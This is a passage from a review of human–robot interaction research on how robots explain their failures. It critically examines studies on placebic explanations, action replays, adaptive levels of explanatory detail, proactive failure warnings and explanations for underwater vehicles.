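| No reason | 9 of 15 | 6 of 25 |
| Placebic reason | 14 of 15 | 6 of 25 |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 | 10 of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the familiar form of a request plus a reason, and consider the content when agreeing would inconvenience them.

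However, the groups were small, and the effect of the placebic reason amounts to a difference of five people out of 15. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, varied the kind of reason and found that compliance depended on it, which suggests that people paid some attention to the content.

People who let a stranger use a copier haven't claimed to understand anything, so their compliance is weak evidence of confidence. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing confidence in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan a diet for their mother. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got placebic ones, such as a request to enter her age, weight and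 height because the algorithm takes them into account.

Two of the ten people given no explanation agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with eight in the placebic group and six in the group given real explanations. Two people in the group without explanations agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", as did nine in the placebic group and ten in the group with real explanations. The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

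These numbers are striking but tentative. Each group had only ten people, so Eiband and colleagues sensibly described their data without running significance tests. They did not check whether people who felt they understood the app actually did. The placebic text was also not entirely empty, because it stated that the recommended meal would give the best result, and some people may have chosen the salad for that reason.

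Other experiments found the reverse. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people used an AI's prediction to help them judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some read bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction, and fewer of these people followed the AI. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that, in an image-classification task, explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate the system's accuracy.

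People may discount an explanation when something about it seems wrong. If so, participants could easily accept a history-only message, because every step in it is true, they saw the robot carry out those steps, and nothing in the text is odd enough to make them question it. But the message lacks the "because" that made the placebic reasons look like reasons, so the two are at most loosely similar.

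The result for large favours also suggests that history-only messages might have less effect on an operator deciding whether to send a boat to a wind farm. That operator has reason to read carefully, whereas the participants in the inspection study lost nothing by being wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this possibility with robots.

### Knowing what happened and knowing why

Another possible explanation is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the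 mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they rated it lower. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, of stories such as film plots, or of procedures such as how to cook pasta.

An action history is much more like a story or a procedure than a mechanism. Someone who reads that the robot set off, followed its route and slowed to a halt can judge fairly well whether they know what it did. But they make a mistake if they take that knowledge as a sign that they also know why it stopped. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes this mistake in people learning about natural phenomena, who assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism.

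Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested a related confusion between knowing how to use a device and knowing how its parts make it work. They asked 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices. Students who saw pictures of whole devices rated their understanding 5.37 out of 7 on average, while those who saw the same devices with their parts exposed rated it 4.22. Seeing the parts apparently reminded students of what they didn't know. A history-only message contains no such reminder, because it describes only movements that anyone watching could see.

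Robb and colleagues' wording may have encouraged the same confusion. They asked people to identify what had occurred, so a participant could have taken the confidence rating to be partly about the sequence of events. The history-only message confirmed that sequence, so some of the added confidence would then have been justified, even though it was not about the question the researchers scored.

Ease of processing could matter too, because people tend to treat information that comes to mind easily as a sign that they know something. Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, asked people to imagine landing a small plane after the pilot was incapacitated. Some first watched a silent video of a landing, filmed from behind the pilots so that their hands were hidden. A retired airline pilot called it "100% useless" as instruction.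 In the first experiment, with 198 people, those who watched the video rated their confidence in landing without dying at an average of 37.8 out of 100, compared with 29.4 for those who did not.

Like a history-only message, that video shows real, relevant actions but leaves out what a person would need to know. But its effect was unstable. In a second experiment, with 582 people, the effect appeared only when the question about surviving came first. When people first rated whether they could land as well as a pilot, the video did not change either answer. The evidence that ease caused the effect is also mixed, because people who watched the video did not, on average, find it easier to imagine landing the plane. And the ratings concerned people's own ability, not their diagnosis of a fault.

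Studies of explanations for AI predictions are closer to the robot's case. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several kinds of explanation of a machine-learning model. Those that participants found easy to understand conveyed their content better but also misled people more about what they left unspecified. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chromik and others in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. Like the explanations that misled people more in the 2023 study, a history-only message is easy to follow and leaves something unspecified, in this case the cause.

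For robots, each of these accounts is still conjecture. Robb and colleagues did not measure how easy the messages were to read or ask anyone to explain a failure in their own words. Their control message added no information, but for the low battery it was only about a third as long as the history-only message, so we cannot tell from it what an equally long empty message would do. The accounts make different predictions, however. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. For the inspection robot, a closer match than the control message would describe the site or the robot's paintwork at the same length as the history-only message. If this filler raised confidence just as much, the steps themselves would not be responsible. If people are instead mistaking what happened for why it happened, asking them to write down the cause before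 they rate their confidence should shrink the effect, much as writing out how a zipper works lowered people's ratings of their own understanding.

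## Replaying a robot's past actions after the scene has changed

Participants in the inspection study read about movements they had just watched, but a robot can also show its past actions by repeating them. Han and Yanco studied such replays in *Communicating Missing Causal Information to Explain a Robot's Past Behavior* (2023). Their robot repeated its movements after the objects that explained them were gone or had been replaced. Viewers saw it reach for or steer around things that were no longer there, and had to work out what it had been responding to. Han and Yanco call the facts viewers lacked *missing causal information*.

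Two shorter papers, both written while the full paper was under review, describe the experiment and summarise its results. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) focuses on the replay software. *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses which actions a robot should mention.

### Three scenes and three kinds of cue

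The robot was a Fetch, like the one in the household study. It was collecting machine parts into a caddy, a container with several sections. Things went wrong, or at least oddly, at three points:

| Scene | What had happened | What viewers had to infer | What the robot told them (reworded) | What it projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | The robot mistook a torn-up wood chip for the bottom half of a gearbox and picked it up | Where it had picked up the item | It picked up a gearbox bottom "from here" | A green area marking the item |
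| Driving | It went around an obstacle on its way to the caddy | Why it had made a detour | It did not go straight because there was something on the floor, ahead and to its left | Yellow dots for the obstacle and purple arrows for the path |
| Placing | It put the item into the wrong section of the caddy | Which section it had used | It put the gearbox bottom in the near right section | A white cube in that section |

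Han and Yanco tested three kinds of cue. The robot repeated its movements (a *physical replay*), spoke, or projected markers onto the table, floor or caddy. They tested speech, projection or both, with and without the physical replay. The experiment had 665 participants. Neither of the 2022 papers gives the group sizes, but if each of the seven possible combinations of cues had its own group of equal size, there were 95 people in each, compared with 13 to 15 in the household study.

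The robot's spoken sentence about the detour is a context explanation because it gives the reason for the detour. The sentences about picking and placing only report a past action and its location. The robot could not say what had gone wrong in those scenes because it had not detected its mistakes. Its sentence about picking is partly false, since the item was a piece of wood.

A viewer who correctly identifies where the robot picked up the item has not yet diagnosed the error, because they also need to know what was lying there. Similarly, a viewer who learns that the item went into the near right section will see a mistake only if they know that it belonged in the large section on the left.

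### Why an exact replay can leave out the cause

The replay software works roughly as follows:

1. **Dividing the task.** Programmers write the task as a *behaviour tree*, a branching structure that keeps each behaviour, such as picking up a part, separate from the others.
2. **Choosing what to record.** They select a behaviour that the robot may need to replay and add code that starts recording before it and stops afterwards.
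3. **Storing the messages.** While the behaviour runs, a database stores the commands to the arm, torso, head, gripper and wheels, each with its time. It can also store speech and the data behind the projected markers.
4. **Replaying them.** The software retrieves the messages and sends them out again in step with a common clock, so that the robot repeats the movements at their original pace.

The stored commands result from what the robot perceived and planned, and different perceptions can lead to the same commands. A robot that curves to the right may have been avoiding a box, a spill or a false reading from its own sensor. Even an exact replay would look the same in each case. Viewers can see the reason for the curve while the obstacle is still on the floor, but once it is gone they can see only the movement.

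The projected markers restore some of this context because they come from stored perceptions. The yellow dots, for example, are points that the robot's laser scanner measured. But the markers can only show what the robot perceived. The scanner detected an obstacle and its location but did not identify the object. In the picking scene, the green area shows where the robot saw a gearbox bottom, but it does not show that the robot was wrong.

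The replay is also inexact. After repeating the detour, the robot ended up a few centimetres from its original destination. Han, Williams and Yanco point out that the gripper may then no longer be above the right section of the caddy. A viewer would see the robot put the item somewhere it never put it in the original run. The researchers suggest recording intermediate goals for the wheels to correct the drift.

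Because of the second step, a robot can replay only the behaviours that someone chose to record in advance. If it fails in an unexpected part of the task, it may have nothing to replay.

### Which cue helped with which inference

The combination of movement, speech and projection gave the best overall results for accuracy across the three scenes. The single cues had different strengths, according to the two 2022 papers:

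| Inference | Projection alone | Speech alone |
|---|---|---|
| Where the robot picked up the item | Quick for more people, but more people also said they could not tell | Quick for more people, but more people also said they could not tell |
| Why it made a detour | The best single cue; 60% worked out the reason | Not singled out |
| Where it placed the item | Not singled out | The best single cue, and quick |

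Physical replay took a long time but, in the researchers' words, "ensured inference accuracy". They say this when discussing the picking scene, where the other two cues on their own left more people without an answer. It is unclear whether they mean it to apply to the other scenes.

The 60% is the only percentage in either summary, and it has no comparison figure. Han, Williams and Yanco report it under efficiency, so it may count only people who answered quickly. On that measure, about four in ten people did not get the reason for the detour from the projection, even though it was the best single cue for the detour.

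The two papers do not explain why the cues differed, but some of the reasons seem fairly clear. A caddy has only a few sections, so "near right" is enough to identify one. Because a table has many possible spots, "from here" is clear only when the gripper is hovering over the right one. If the robot used the same sentence without moving its arm, it is not surprising that some listeners were confused.

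The detour result is harder to explain, because the spoken sentence contains the answer. Listeners may have struggled to translate the robot's left into their own, whereas the projection showed the obstacle where it had been. Or the researchers may have scored the obstacle's location as well as the reason for the detour. The summaries do not give enough detail to tell.

The success of the full combination is hard to interpret because, like the longest message in the inspection study, it had the most information, and viewers probably spent the most time with it. Comparing speech and projection with and without the repeated movements would show what the movements add. The experiment apparently included both conditions, but neither summary reports that comparison.

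### Confidence, trust and workload

Participants also rated their confidence in each inference, their trust in the robot and their workload. The 2022 papers give no results for confidence, so it is unclear whether it rose with accuracy. Han, Williams and Yanco report "no conclusive findings" for trust and workload, so the results do not show that replay increases trust. The differences may have been small, or inconsistent between scenes or conditions.

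In the picking scene, more of those who had only speech or only projection said that they could not get the answer, so at least some people recognised that the cue had not told them enough. In the inspection study, by contrast, history-only messages made people more confident without improving their diagnoses. The picking result is only weak evidence of how well people judged their own understanding, because it doesn't show how confident people were when they gave a wrong answer.

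Viewers in the two studies also had to answer different questions. In the picking scene, they had to say where an action took place, which the movement itself shows, whereas in the inspection study they had to say why a robot had stopped. A record of past actions can therefore be quite informative about one question and nearly useless for another. The detour scene in Han and Yanco's experiment is the most similar to the inspection study, because viewers can see the movement but not its cause. If seeing only the movement gives viewers misplaced confidence in any scene, it probably does so in this one, and comparing those viewers' confidence with their accuracy would test this directly.

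A smaller experiment tested some related cues with a robot in the same room. Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld had 24 people each experience four modes of explanation for four types of failure while a robot moved blocks. The modes, some chosen to repeat combinations from earlier research, included head movement alone, head movement with arm movement, and head movement with a projected image, as Ngo's thesis (2024) describes. Participants preferred speech to the non-verbal and visual cues because it was more like human behaviour, but this does not show that speech helped them find the cause of a failure. The experiment also concerned explaining failures during the task, so it did not test how to reconstruct a scene that had since changed.

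### Mentioning only the actions that caused the outcome

A full replay includes every movement, and describing them all aloud would be tedious. Han, Kim and colleagues propose that a robot mention only its *causal actions*, those that directly bring about an outcome. They cite earlier findings that people prefer brief explanations and do better with them.

The robot mentions an action only if the action immediately changes the environment. The picking scene has five steps: start, perceive, reach above the object, pick it up, and reset. Only picking up the object changes the environment, so the robot mentions only that step. It speaks just before lowering its gripper onto the object, and begins with "Ok" to get the listener's attention.

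The idea comes from psychological research on how people learn by watching others. In one study the researchers cite, infants copied actions that were necessary for the next step and ignored unnecessary ones next to them. In another, words such as "here" and "there" helped mark an action as intentional. The researchers also acknowledge evidence that people *overimitate*, copying steps with no causal role because they take them to be the proper method. An infant who copies the useful part of a demonstration is learning how to achieve a result, which is a rather different problem from finding out why a robot produced the wrong result.

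The direct evidence for the proposal comes from Han and Yanco's experiment and is limited. The experiment compared movement, speech and projection as ways of presenting information. Han, Kim and colleagues do not report comparing a robot that mentioned only selected actions with one that described them all, so the results cannot show that selecting actions helped.

The rule also works poorly for the experiment's own scenes. In the picking scene, the robot erred when it perceived the wood chip as a gearbox bottom. Perceiving changes nothing on the table, so the rule leaves out the step where the error occurred and keeps the later step where it became visible. The same is true of the wrong caddy section, which the robot had also misrecognised. In the detour scene, the causal order is reversed, because the environment changed what the robot did. The robot's explanation was adequate only because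 it named the obstacle, which is not an action.

A check for immediate changes could also miss delayed effects. The hard work that drained the inspection robot's battery may not have changed anything around the robot at the time, so the check could easily drop the one past event that explained why the robot later stopped. A stricter test would keep a step only if changing it would have changed the outcome. Both the perception step and the hard work would pass this test, but applying it requires a model of how each step affects the others, which takes more effort to build than a check for immediate changes.

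*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of how robots generate explanations, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The narrower kind covers only the sequence of actions the robot carries out. The broader kind also considers actions it could have taken but did not, and perceptions it disregarded, because these may have caused an unexpected result. The selection rule produces the narrower kind, since it can shorten the sequence but cannot add anything from outside it.

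Wang and colleagues instead choose actions that are likely to surprise the user. For each action, their robot keeps a set of the actions that the user expects to come next. If the next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and then adds it to the set, assuming the user has now learned the pattern. The explanation gives the belief that led to the action and what the robot intends to do. For example, the dishwasher robot says that the door is closed and that it is going to open it.

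Surprise is probably a better guide than immediate change for the detour, since people expect a robot to drive straight when the floor looks clear. But it would not help with the wood chip, because people also expect a robot to pick something up after reaching for it. If the robot explained itself, it would give its mistaken belief as the reason.

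## Repeated failures and failures announced in advance

Wang and colleagues' robot does not explain the same surprising action twice. The same idea could apply to failures, since someone who already knows a robot can't lift heavy boxes may not need the full explanation every time. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) tested this with people who helped a robot through 11 failures in one session.

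### A robot that needs help filling a shelf

Each participant worked with a Baxter robot to put 16 household objects on a shelf. In each of four rounds, the participant set four objects on a table, and the robot tried to pick up each one, carry it to the shelf and place it there. It succeeded with seven objects and failed with the other nine in ways the researchers had planned. In a *pick failure*, the object did not fit the gripper; in a *carry failure*, it was too heavy for the arm; and in a *place failure*, its destination was out of reach. After each failure, the participant had to hand the object to the robot or take it from the robot and put it on the shelf.

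The robot spoke at one of three levels of detail, which Khanna and colleagues based on the explanation types from earlier research. Unlike the household robot, it also asked for help. Lightly reworded, the messages about a place failure are these:

| Level | Explanation | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Low (action-only) | The robot can't place the object. | Place it. |
| Medium (context) | The robot can't place the object because the destination is out of reach. | Could you place the object? |
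| High (context-and-history) | The robot can carry the object but can't place it because the destination is out of reach. | Could you place the object on the part of the shelf that the robot can't reach? |

Compared with the medium level, the high level adds the last action the robot completed and a more specific request. Any difference between the two levels could come from either addition.

At every level, the robot also shook its head and made a movement that hinted at the problem, such as stopping its arm near the lower part of the shelf. Pilot studies had shown that people needed such hints, especially when the robot said little.

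The final sample was 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot, 11 in each of five groups. (The paper reports 69 recruits and 12 exclusions, which would leave 57.) Three groups heard the same level in every round. A *slow-decay* group heard the high level first, then medium, then low, and the robot did not speak in the last round. A *rapid-decay* group heard the high level in the first round and the low level in the other three.

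### What people needed to hear the first time

Three of the five groups heard the high level in round 1, so the comparison is between 33 people at that level and 11 at each of the others. These are the shares of people who resolved each failure:

| Level in round 1 | Pick failure | Carry failure | Place failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Medium | 100% | 55% | 27% |
| High | 100% | 97% | 61% |

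Everyone resolved the pick failure, no matter how little the robot said. People can see a gripper fail to grasp a bag, and the remedy is the same whether the bag is too big or too slippery.

Place failures were much harder. Khanna and colleagues think people may have understood that the robot needed help but missed that it could not reach the lower shelf, and so put the box on the upper one. People did significantly better at the high level than at the low level (p = 0.034). The high-level message included the history that the robot could carry the box, which participants had just watched it do. The request to use the part of the shelf out of the robot's reach probably helped more, because it specified where the box should go. The study could have tested this with a group that heard the cause and the specific request but not the history.

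For carry failures, people did worst at the medium level. Six of 11 succeeded, compared with nine of 11 at the low level and 32 of 33 at the high level, and people at the medium level also took longer. The researchers suggest that extra information can hinder people if it does not point to a cause or a remedy, but the medium message included the cause, the object's weight, and a request to carry the object. The low and medium levels differed by only three successes, which could easily be chance. The difference in time is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.0061), and nothing in either message obviously explains it.

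### Did an earlier explanation still help later?

By round 3, at least eight of the 11 people in every group could deal with a carry failure. Place failures again separated the groups. The robot had one in rounds 1, 3 and 4, always with the same pen box, and none in round 2:

| Group | Messages about place failures | Successes in round 3 | Successes in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low | Low, low, low | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
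| Fixed medium | Medium, medium, medium | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Fixed high | High, high, high | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Slow decay | High, low, none | 2 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Rapid decay | High, low, low | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that people respond better to a short explanation if they have heard a detailed one before, but the round 3 results give this little support. If people had remembered the full explanation from round 1, the decay groups should have done much better than the group that had only heard the low level of explanation. The decay groups had six successes out of 22 in total, compared with two out of 11 for the low-level group.

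The two decay groups had also heard the same messages about place failures up to that point, yet one had twice as many successes as the other. Chance can produce a difference of that size in groups this small.

The researchers also conclude that the decay groups ended up performing about as well as the fixed-high group. But the round 3 counts for the slow-decay group, two of 11 against eight of 11 in the fixed-high group, suggest otherwise (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The better evidence for a lasting benefit is that the rapid-decay group resolved place failures faster than the fixed-low group in round 3 (p = 0.039). However, the paper reports identical results for the overall test of these times and the test of satisfaction in round 1 (H = 2.47, p = 0.29), so one of the two is probably a copying error.

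Round 4 looks better for both decay groups, although it is odd that an explanation from round 1 would help more in round 4 than in round 3. The paper's text says the slow-decay group's performance fell when the robot stopped speaking. This may refer to speed, because the group's success rate rose.

Practice alone doesn't seem to have taught people how to deal with a place failure. The fixed-low group had two successes each time, with the same box and the same message. A robot can probably drop the details early when the remedy is visible, as with a pick failure, but it should keep naming the destination until the person has put the box there correctly. Correct placement is a better signal for when to reduce detail than the number of rounds, and Khanna and colleagues suggest using past success to decide how fast to reduce it.

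After each round, participants answered eight questions about their satisfaction with the explanations, including whether they felt they understood them. The groups did not differ significantly in rounds 1, 3 or 4. According to the abstract, satisfaction depended partly on what people had heard earlier, but these tests do not show that. The groups were small, so the tests could have missed a real difference, and in the first round people had nothing to compare their explanation with. Still, the level of detail had a large effect on whether people put the box in the right place and no detectable effect on how well informed they felt. Someone who put the box on the wrong shelf may well have thought they had done what the robot asked.

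### Adjusting the detail to the listener's reactions

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust explanations to the individual. *Adapting Robot’s Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior* (Naoum, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of the same 55 people to test whether a robot could choose the level of detail from their faces, gaze and gestures.

The researchers first used software to estimate from each person's face how likely an observer would be to see confusion, on a scale from 0 to 1. They labeled a case as confused if this value was above 0.7 when the robot asked for help, rose by 0.05 at that point, or had risen earlier and not come down again. They then trained a model to predict these labels from the type of failure, any drop in the level of detail, and the person's reactions to the current failure and the last similar one.

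The robot would start at the high level and apply this rule at each later failure:

1. Predict whether the person would be confused by one level less. If not, reduce the detail.
2. If so, predict whether the current level would also confuse them. If it would, add detail.
3. Otherwise, stay at the current level.

The model correctly predicted whether people were confused in 89.5% of cases when tested on people who were not in its training data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "not confused" would have been right in about 79.5% of cases, and the model's inputs included some of the facial readings that the researchers used to define confusion.

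Naoum and colleagues compared the rule's advice with what had happened in the recordings:

| Advice | What the robot had done | Cases | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detail | Had not added detail | 56 | 50 |
| Same detail | Had kept the level | 13 | 1 |
| Less detail | Had reduced it | 49 | 2 |
| Less detail | Had not reduced it | 321 | 37 |

The first row shows that the model could often predict when people would look confused. The researchers take it as a sign that more detail could have prevented the confusion, but this is unknown because the robot in the recordings never increased its level of detail. The rule also missed many people, recommending less detail in 39 of the 90 confused cases.

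More basically, a face may not show whether someone has understood. A person who confidently puts the pen box on the wrong shelf may look calm, and the rule would then give them even less detail next time. Checking where the box ended up would catch this mistake. Reactions may also differ between robots and settings. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of 41 people's reactions to a robot that helps find items in a hospital crash cart, emotional patterns vary with the type of failure and over repeated interactions.

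The next step would be to let the rule control a robot while people work with it. Live tests of related systems are feasible. For example, in a study of 28 people, *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) compares a more conventional system with one that detects a robot's errors from people's faces and speech.

### Explaining a failure before the attempt

Baxter always explained its failures after they happened. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) asked whether a robot should speak earlier, as soon as it can detect that an action will fail. Their Fetch robot had to drive to a table, pick a screw from a bin and place it in a caddy.

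The robot ran on a behaviour tree, which divides the goal into subgoals and each subgoal into actions. With the tree alone, the robot can produce a *reactive* explanation:

1. The robot tries to detect a screw, as part of the subgoal of picking one up.
2. The action fails, and so the subgoal fails.
3. The software inserts the names of the failed subgoal and the failed action into a template.

The tree shows where the task broke down but contains no information about why. The researchers therefore listed what the robot takes for granted when it acts, both about itself and about its surroundings, and added *assumption checkers* to the tree. These are nodes that test whether an assumption holds. The part of the tree for detecting a screw works like this:

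1. While the robot carries out its detection actions, one checker continuously tests whether the head camera is supplying up-to-date data.
2. Another checker tests a condition that must hold before a particular action starts.
3. Four more test whether completed actions had the result that the next steps depend on.
4. If an action or a check fails, the robot can try this part of the task up to three times.
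5. If an assumption still doesn't hold, the robot does not go on to the action that depends on it. It inserts the checker's description of the problem into a template.

This produces a *proactive* explanation, in which the robot reports a problem before trying an action that would probably fail. The problem may already exist, for instance because someone has emptied the bin. Like the household robot's fault tree, the method covers only causes that someone anticipated, because the researchers inserted the checkers by hand.

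The study compared three systems. The last example below is invented, but it follows the template:

| System | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | I could not complete my task. | I could not complete my task. |
| Reactive | I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [action]. | I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw. |
| Proactive | [Violated assumption] so I will not be able to [subgoal]. | The caddy is too far away so I will not be able to place screw. |

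The reactive message is worded like a context explanation, but its "because" introduces only another failed action. It is effectively an action-only explanation, so people can't tell from it whether the bin is empty, someone moved it or something is blocking the camera.

### Taking the failed action for the cause

After exclusions, 186 people recruited online each watched three videos, in which an experimenter had emptied the screw bin, moved it while the robot was looking for screws, or put the caddy out of reach. Each person saw every problem once and every system once, in varying combinations. After each video they chose the cause from a list. These are the shares of correct answers:

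| Problem | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive system did significantly better than the other two on all three problems. With the empty bin, 52% of people who heard the reactive message said that the robot could not detect the screws in the bin, although there were none, compared with 5% of the baseline group. The reactive message apparently led many people to treat the failed action as the cause, but it also raised the share of correct answers. The most common answer in the baseline group was "not sure", and a more specific message seems to have moved people from uncertainty to definite answers, some right and some wrong.

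People also rated each system on scales from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| The explanation helped me understand the failure | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
| Confidence in the chosen cause | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
| The robot explained at an appropriate time | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
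| The robot should have explained sooner (lower is better) | 4.71 | 4.91 | 3.74 |

All differences between systems were significant except the one between the baseline and reactive systems on whether the robot should have explained sooner. The researchers used a test designed for separate groups, even though each person rated all three systems. This usually makes real differences harder to detect, so the significant results probably hold.

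Averaged over the three problems, correct answers rose from 39% with the baseline to 45% with the reactive system and 73% with the proactive one. Confidence rose by about half a point from baseline to reactive and by a further 0.28 from reactive to proactive, so the first change raised confidence more than the second but raised accuracy much less. This resembles the misplaced confidence in the inspection study, but the published results don't show how confident people were when they chose the wrong cause.

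LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive systems partly because higher trust should encourage people to adopt robots. However, the robot failed in every video, so it is unclear, as in the inspection study, whether the higher trust was warranted.

### Separating an early message from an informative one

The proactive message came earlier than the reactive one and also named the cause, so the comparison can't show which difference led to the better results. Naming the cause seems the more likely reason for the better diagnoses, because people who are told that the caddy is out of reach know the cause of the failure no matter when the robot tells them.

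The timing ratings also partly reflect what the systems said. The baseline and reactive systems spoke at the same moment, but people rated the reactive system's timing as more appropriate (p = 0.0048). One participant complained that the baseline robot had stood still for quite a while and then given no explanation, and the researchers suggest that people expect a less detailed message to come sooner. These two systems showed no such difference when people were asked whether the robot should have explained sooner, and the proactive system did better on that question too. So people probably appreciated the earlier message, though its content may have inflated their ratings.

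To separate the two effects, an experiment would need all four combinations of timing and content:

| Timing | Without the cause | With the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | The robot will not be able to pick up a screw. | The bin is empty, so the robot will not be able to pick up a screw. |
| After the attempt | The robot could not pick up a screw. | The robot could not pick up a screw because the bin is empty. |

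The reactive system gave late messages without a cause, and the proactive system gave early messages with one. An experiment with all four combinations of timing and cause would give two estimates of the effect of naming the cause, one for early messages and one for late ones. If they differed, the value of the cause would depend on when people hear it. The late message with the cause is easy to build because the checker can detect the problem as before and the robot can wait to mention it until the action has failed. The robot should move the same way in every version, since otherwise only viewers of the late messages would see a failed attempt. No later study seems to have run this comparison.

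Participants should also be able to respond to warnings. The main practical benefit of an early warning is that someone can refill the bin before the robot wastes time on it, which people watching a video can't do. The experiment should include false alarms too. Every warning in the videos concerned a real problem, but a checker with a faulty sensor could interrupt people unnecessarily and stop a robot that would have succeeded.

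### Warnings from past results and before a task

An assumption checker needs someone to think of the assumption. Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, describe a robot that predicts failures from its own record instead. It stores how often each action has succeeded and estimates the chance that a whole plan will work by multiplying the rates:

P(plan succeeds) = P(action 1) × P(action 2) × … × P(action n)

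A plan with three actions that succeed 95%, 90% and 80% of the time has about a 68% chance of succeeding. The formula treats the actions as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is an approximation.

The robot also compares its latest results with patterns from earlier runs. If closing the gripper usually works but has just failed, the closest match may be a run in which the gripper was jammed. The robot can then lower its estimates of success for every action that needs the gripper, including ones it hasn't tried since. It can also reject an instruction that is certain to fail or propose another plan. If someone has labelled the earlier pattern as a jam, the robot can name the likely cause. A long action history can therefore help a robot identify the context, even if reciting that history to a person would explain little. In an online study, people preferred this robot to robots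 without these abilities.

A robot that foresees failure may have to refuse a request. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that trust initially dropped about as much whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better afterwards when it did. A single questionnaire straight after the refusal might have missed that benefit.

Robots can also mention possible failures before they start. In *When to Explain*, Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) brought a robot that fetches objects into the homes of eight older adults. Before one of five tasks, the robot warned that it might not find the object, might meet an obstacle or might struggle to pick the object up. The researchers had planned no failure for that task, so the study can't show whether such a warning helps when something goes wrong.

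At home, participants generally wanted short explanations, but after failures they wanted to know the cause so they could act on it. Six of them later discussed the robot in two focus groups. One group favoured longer explanations, partly for companionship, while the other preferred none, even after a failure. Some people had changed their minds since the home visits, so asking users only once how much detail they want may be a poor way to decide how much a robot should explain.

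## How much detail operators and lay users can use

The older adults who had a robot in their homes disagreed about how much it should explain. Designers can limit an explanation by giving fewer reasons or less detail about each. They can also explain only the comparison a person asks about, or show selected clips of a system at work instead of the whole recording. Experiments on these options have produced conflicting results about which information can be left out.

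### Fewer reasons or less detail

Operators of autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) follow missions on a screen, using limited and often unreliable data from the vehicle. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, built a chat window where operators could ask why a vehicle was doing something. The answers came from an expert's commentary:

1. An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did.
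2. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree that linked each behaviour to its possible reasons, with general reasons at the top and details at the bottom.
3. When an operator asks a question, the software compares the tree with the mission's status and history to find the reasons that could apply.
4. It rates its confidence in each reason as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%).
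5. It inserts the reasons into fixed sentence templates.

The software uses the action history to find likely reasons for what the vehicle did, even if the operator never reads that history. This method works with any kind of vehicle software, but the reasons are an expert's interpretation. If the vehicle acted for a reason the expert had not thought of, the explanation would be wrong.

The researchers varied the answers' *soundness* and *completeness*. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, had borrowed these terms from logic. They defined soundness as how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness as how much of the system it describes ("the whole truth"). Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used the words a little differently. In their study, soundness was the amount of detail in each reason,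 and completeness was the number of possible reasons given. These are reworded answers about a vehicle that is spiralling upwards:

| Soundness | Completeness | First answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | It is getting a GPS fix before its survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres (medium confidence in each) | It is getting a GPS fix before its survey to improve the data (high confidence) |
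| High | Low | It is getting a GPS fix before its survey to improve the data (medium confidence) | The same reason (high confidence) |
| Low | High | It is getting a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth (medium confidence in each) | It is getting a GPS fix (high confidence) |

The researchers left out the fourth combination, a single reason without detail, because they thought it would omit too much to be useful.

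### Operators who already knew the vehicles

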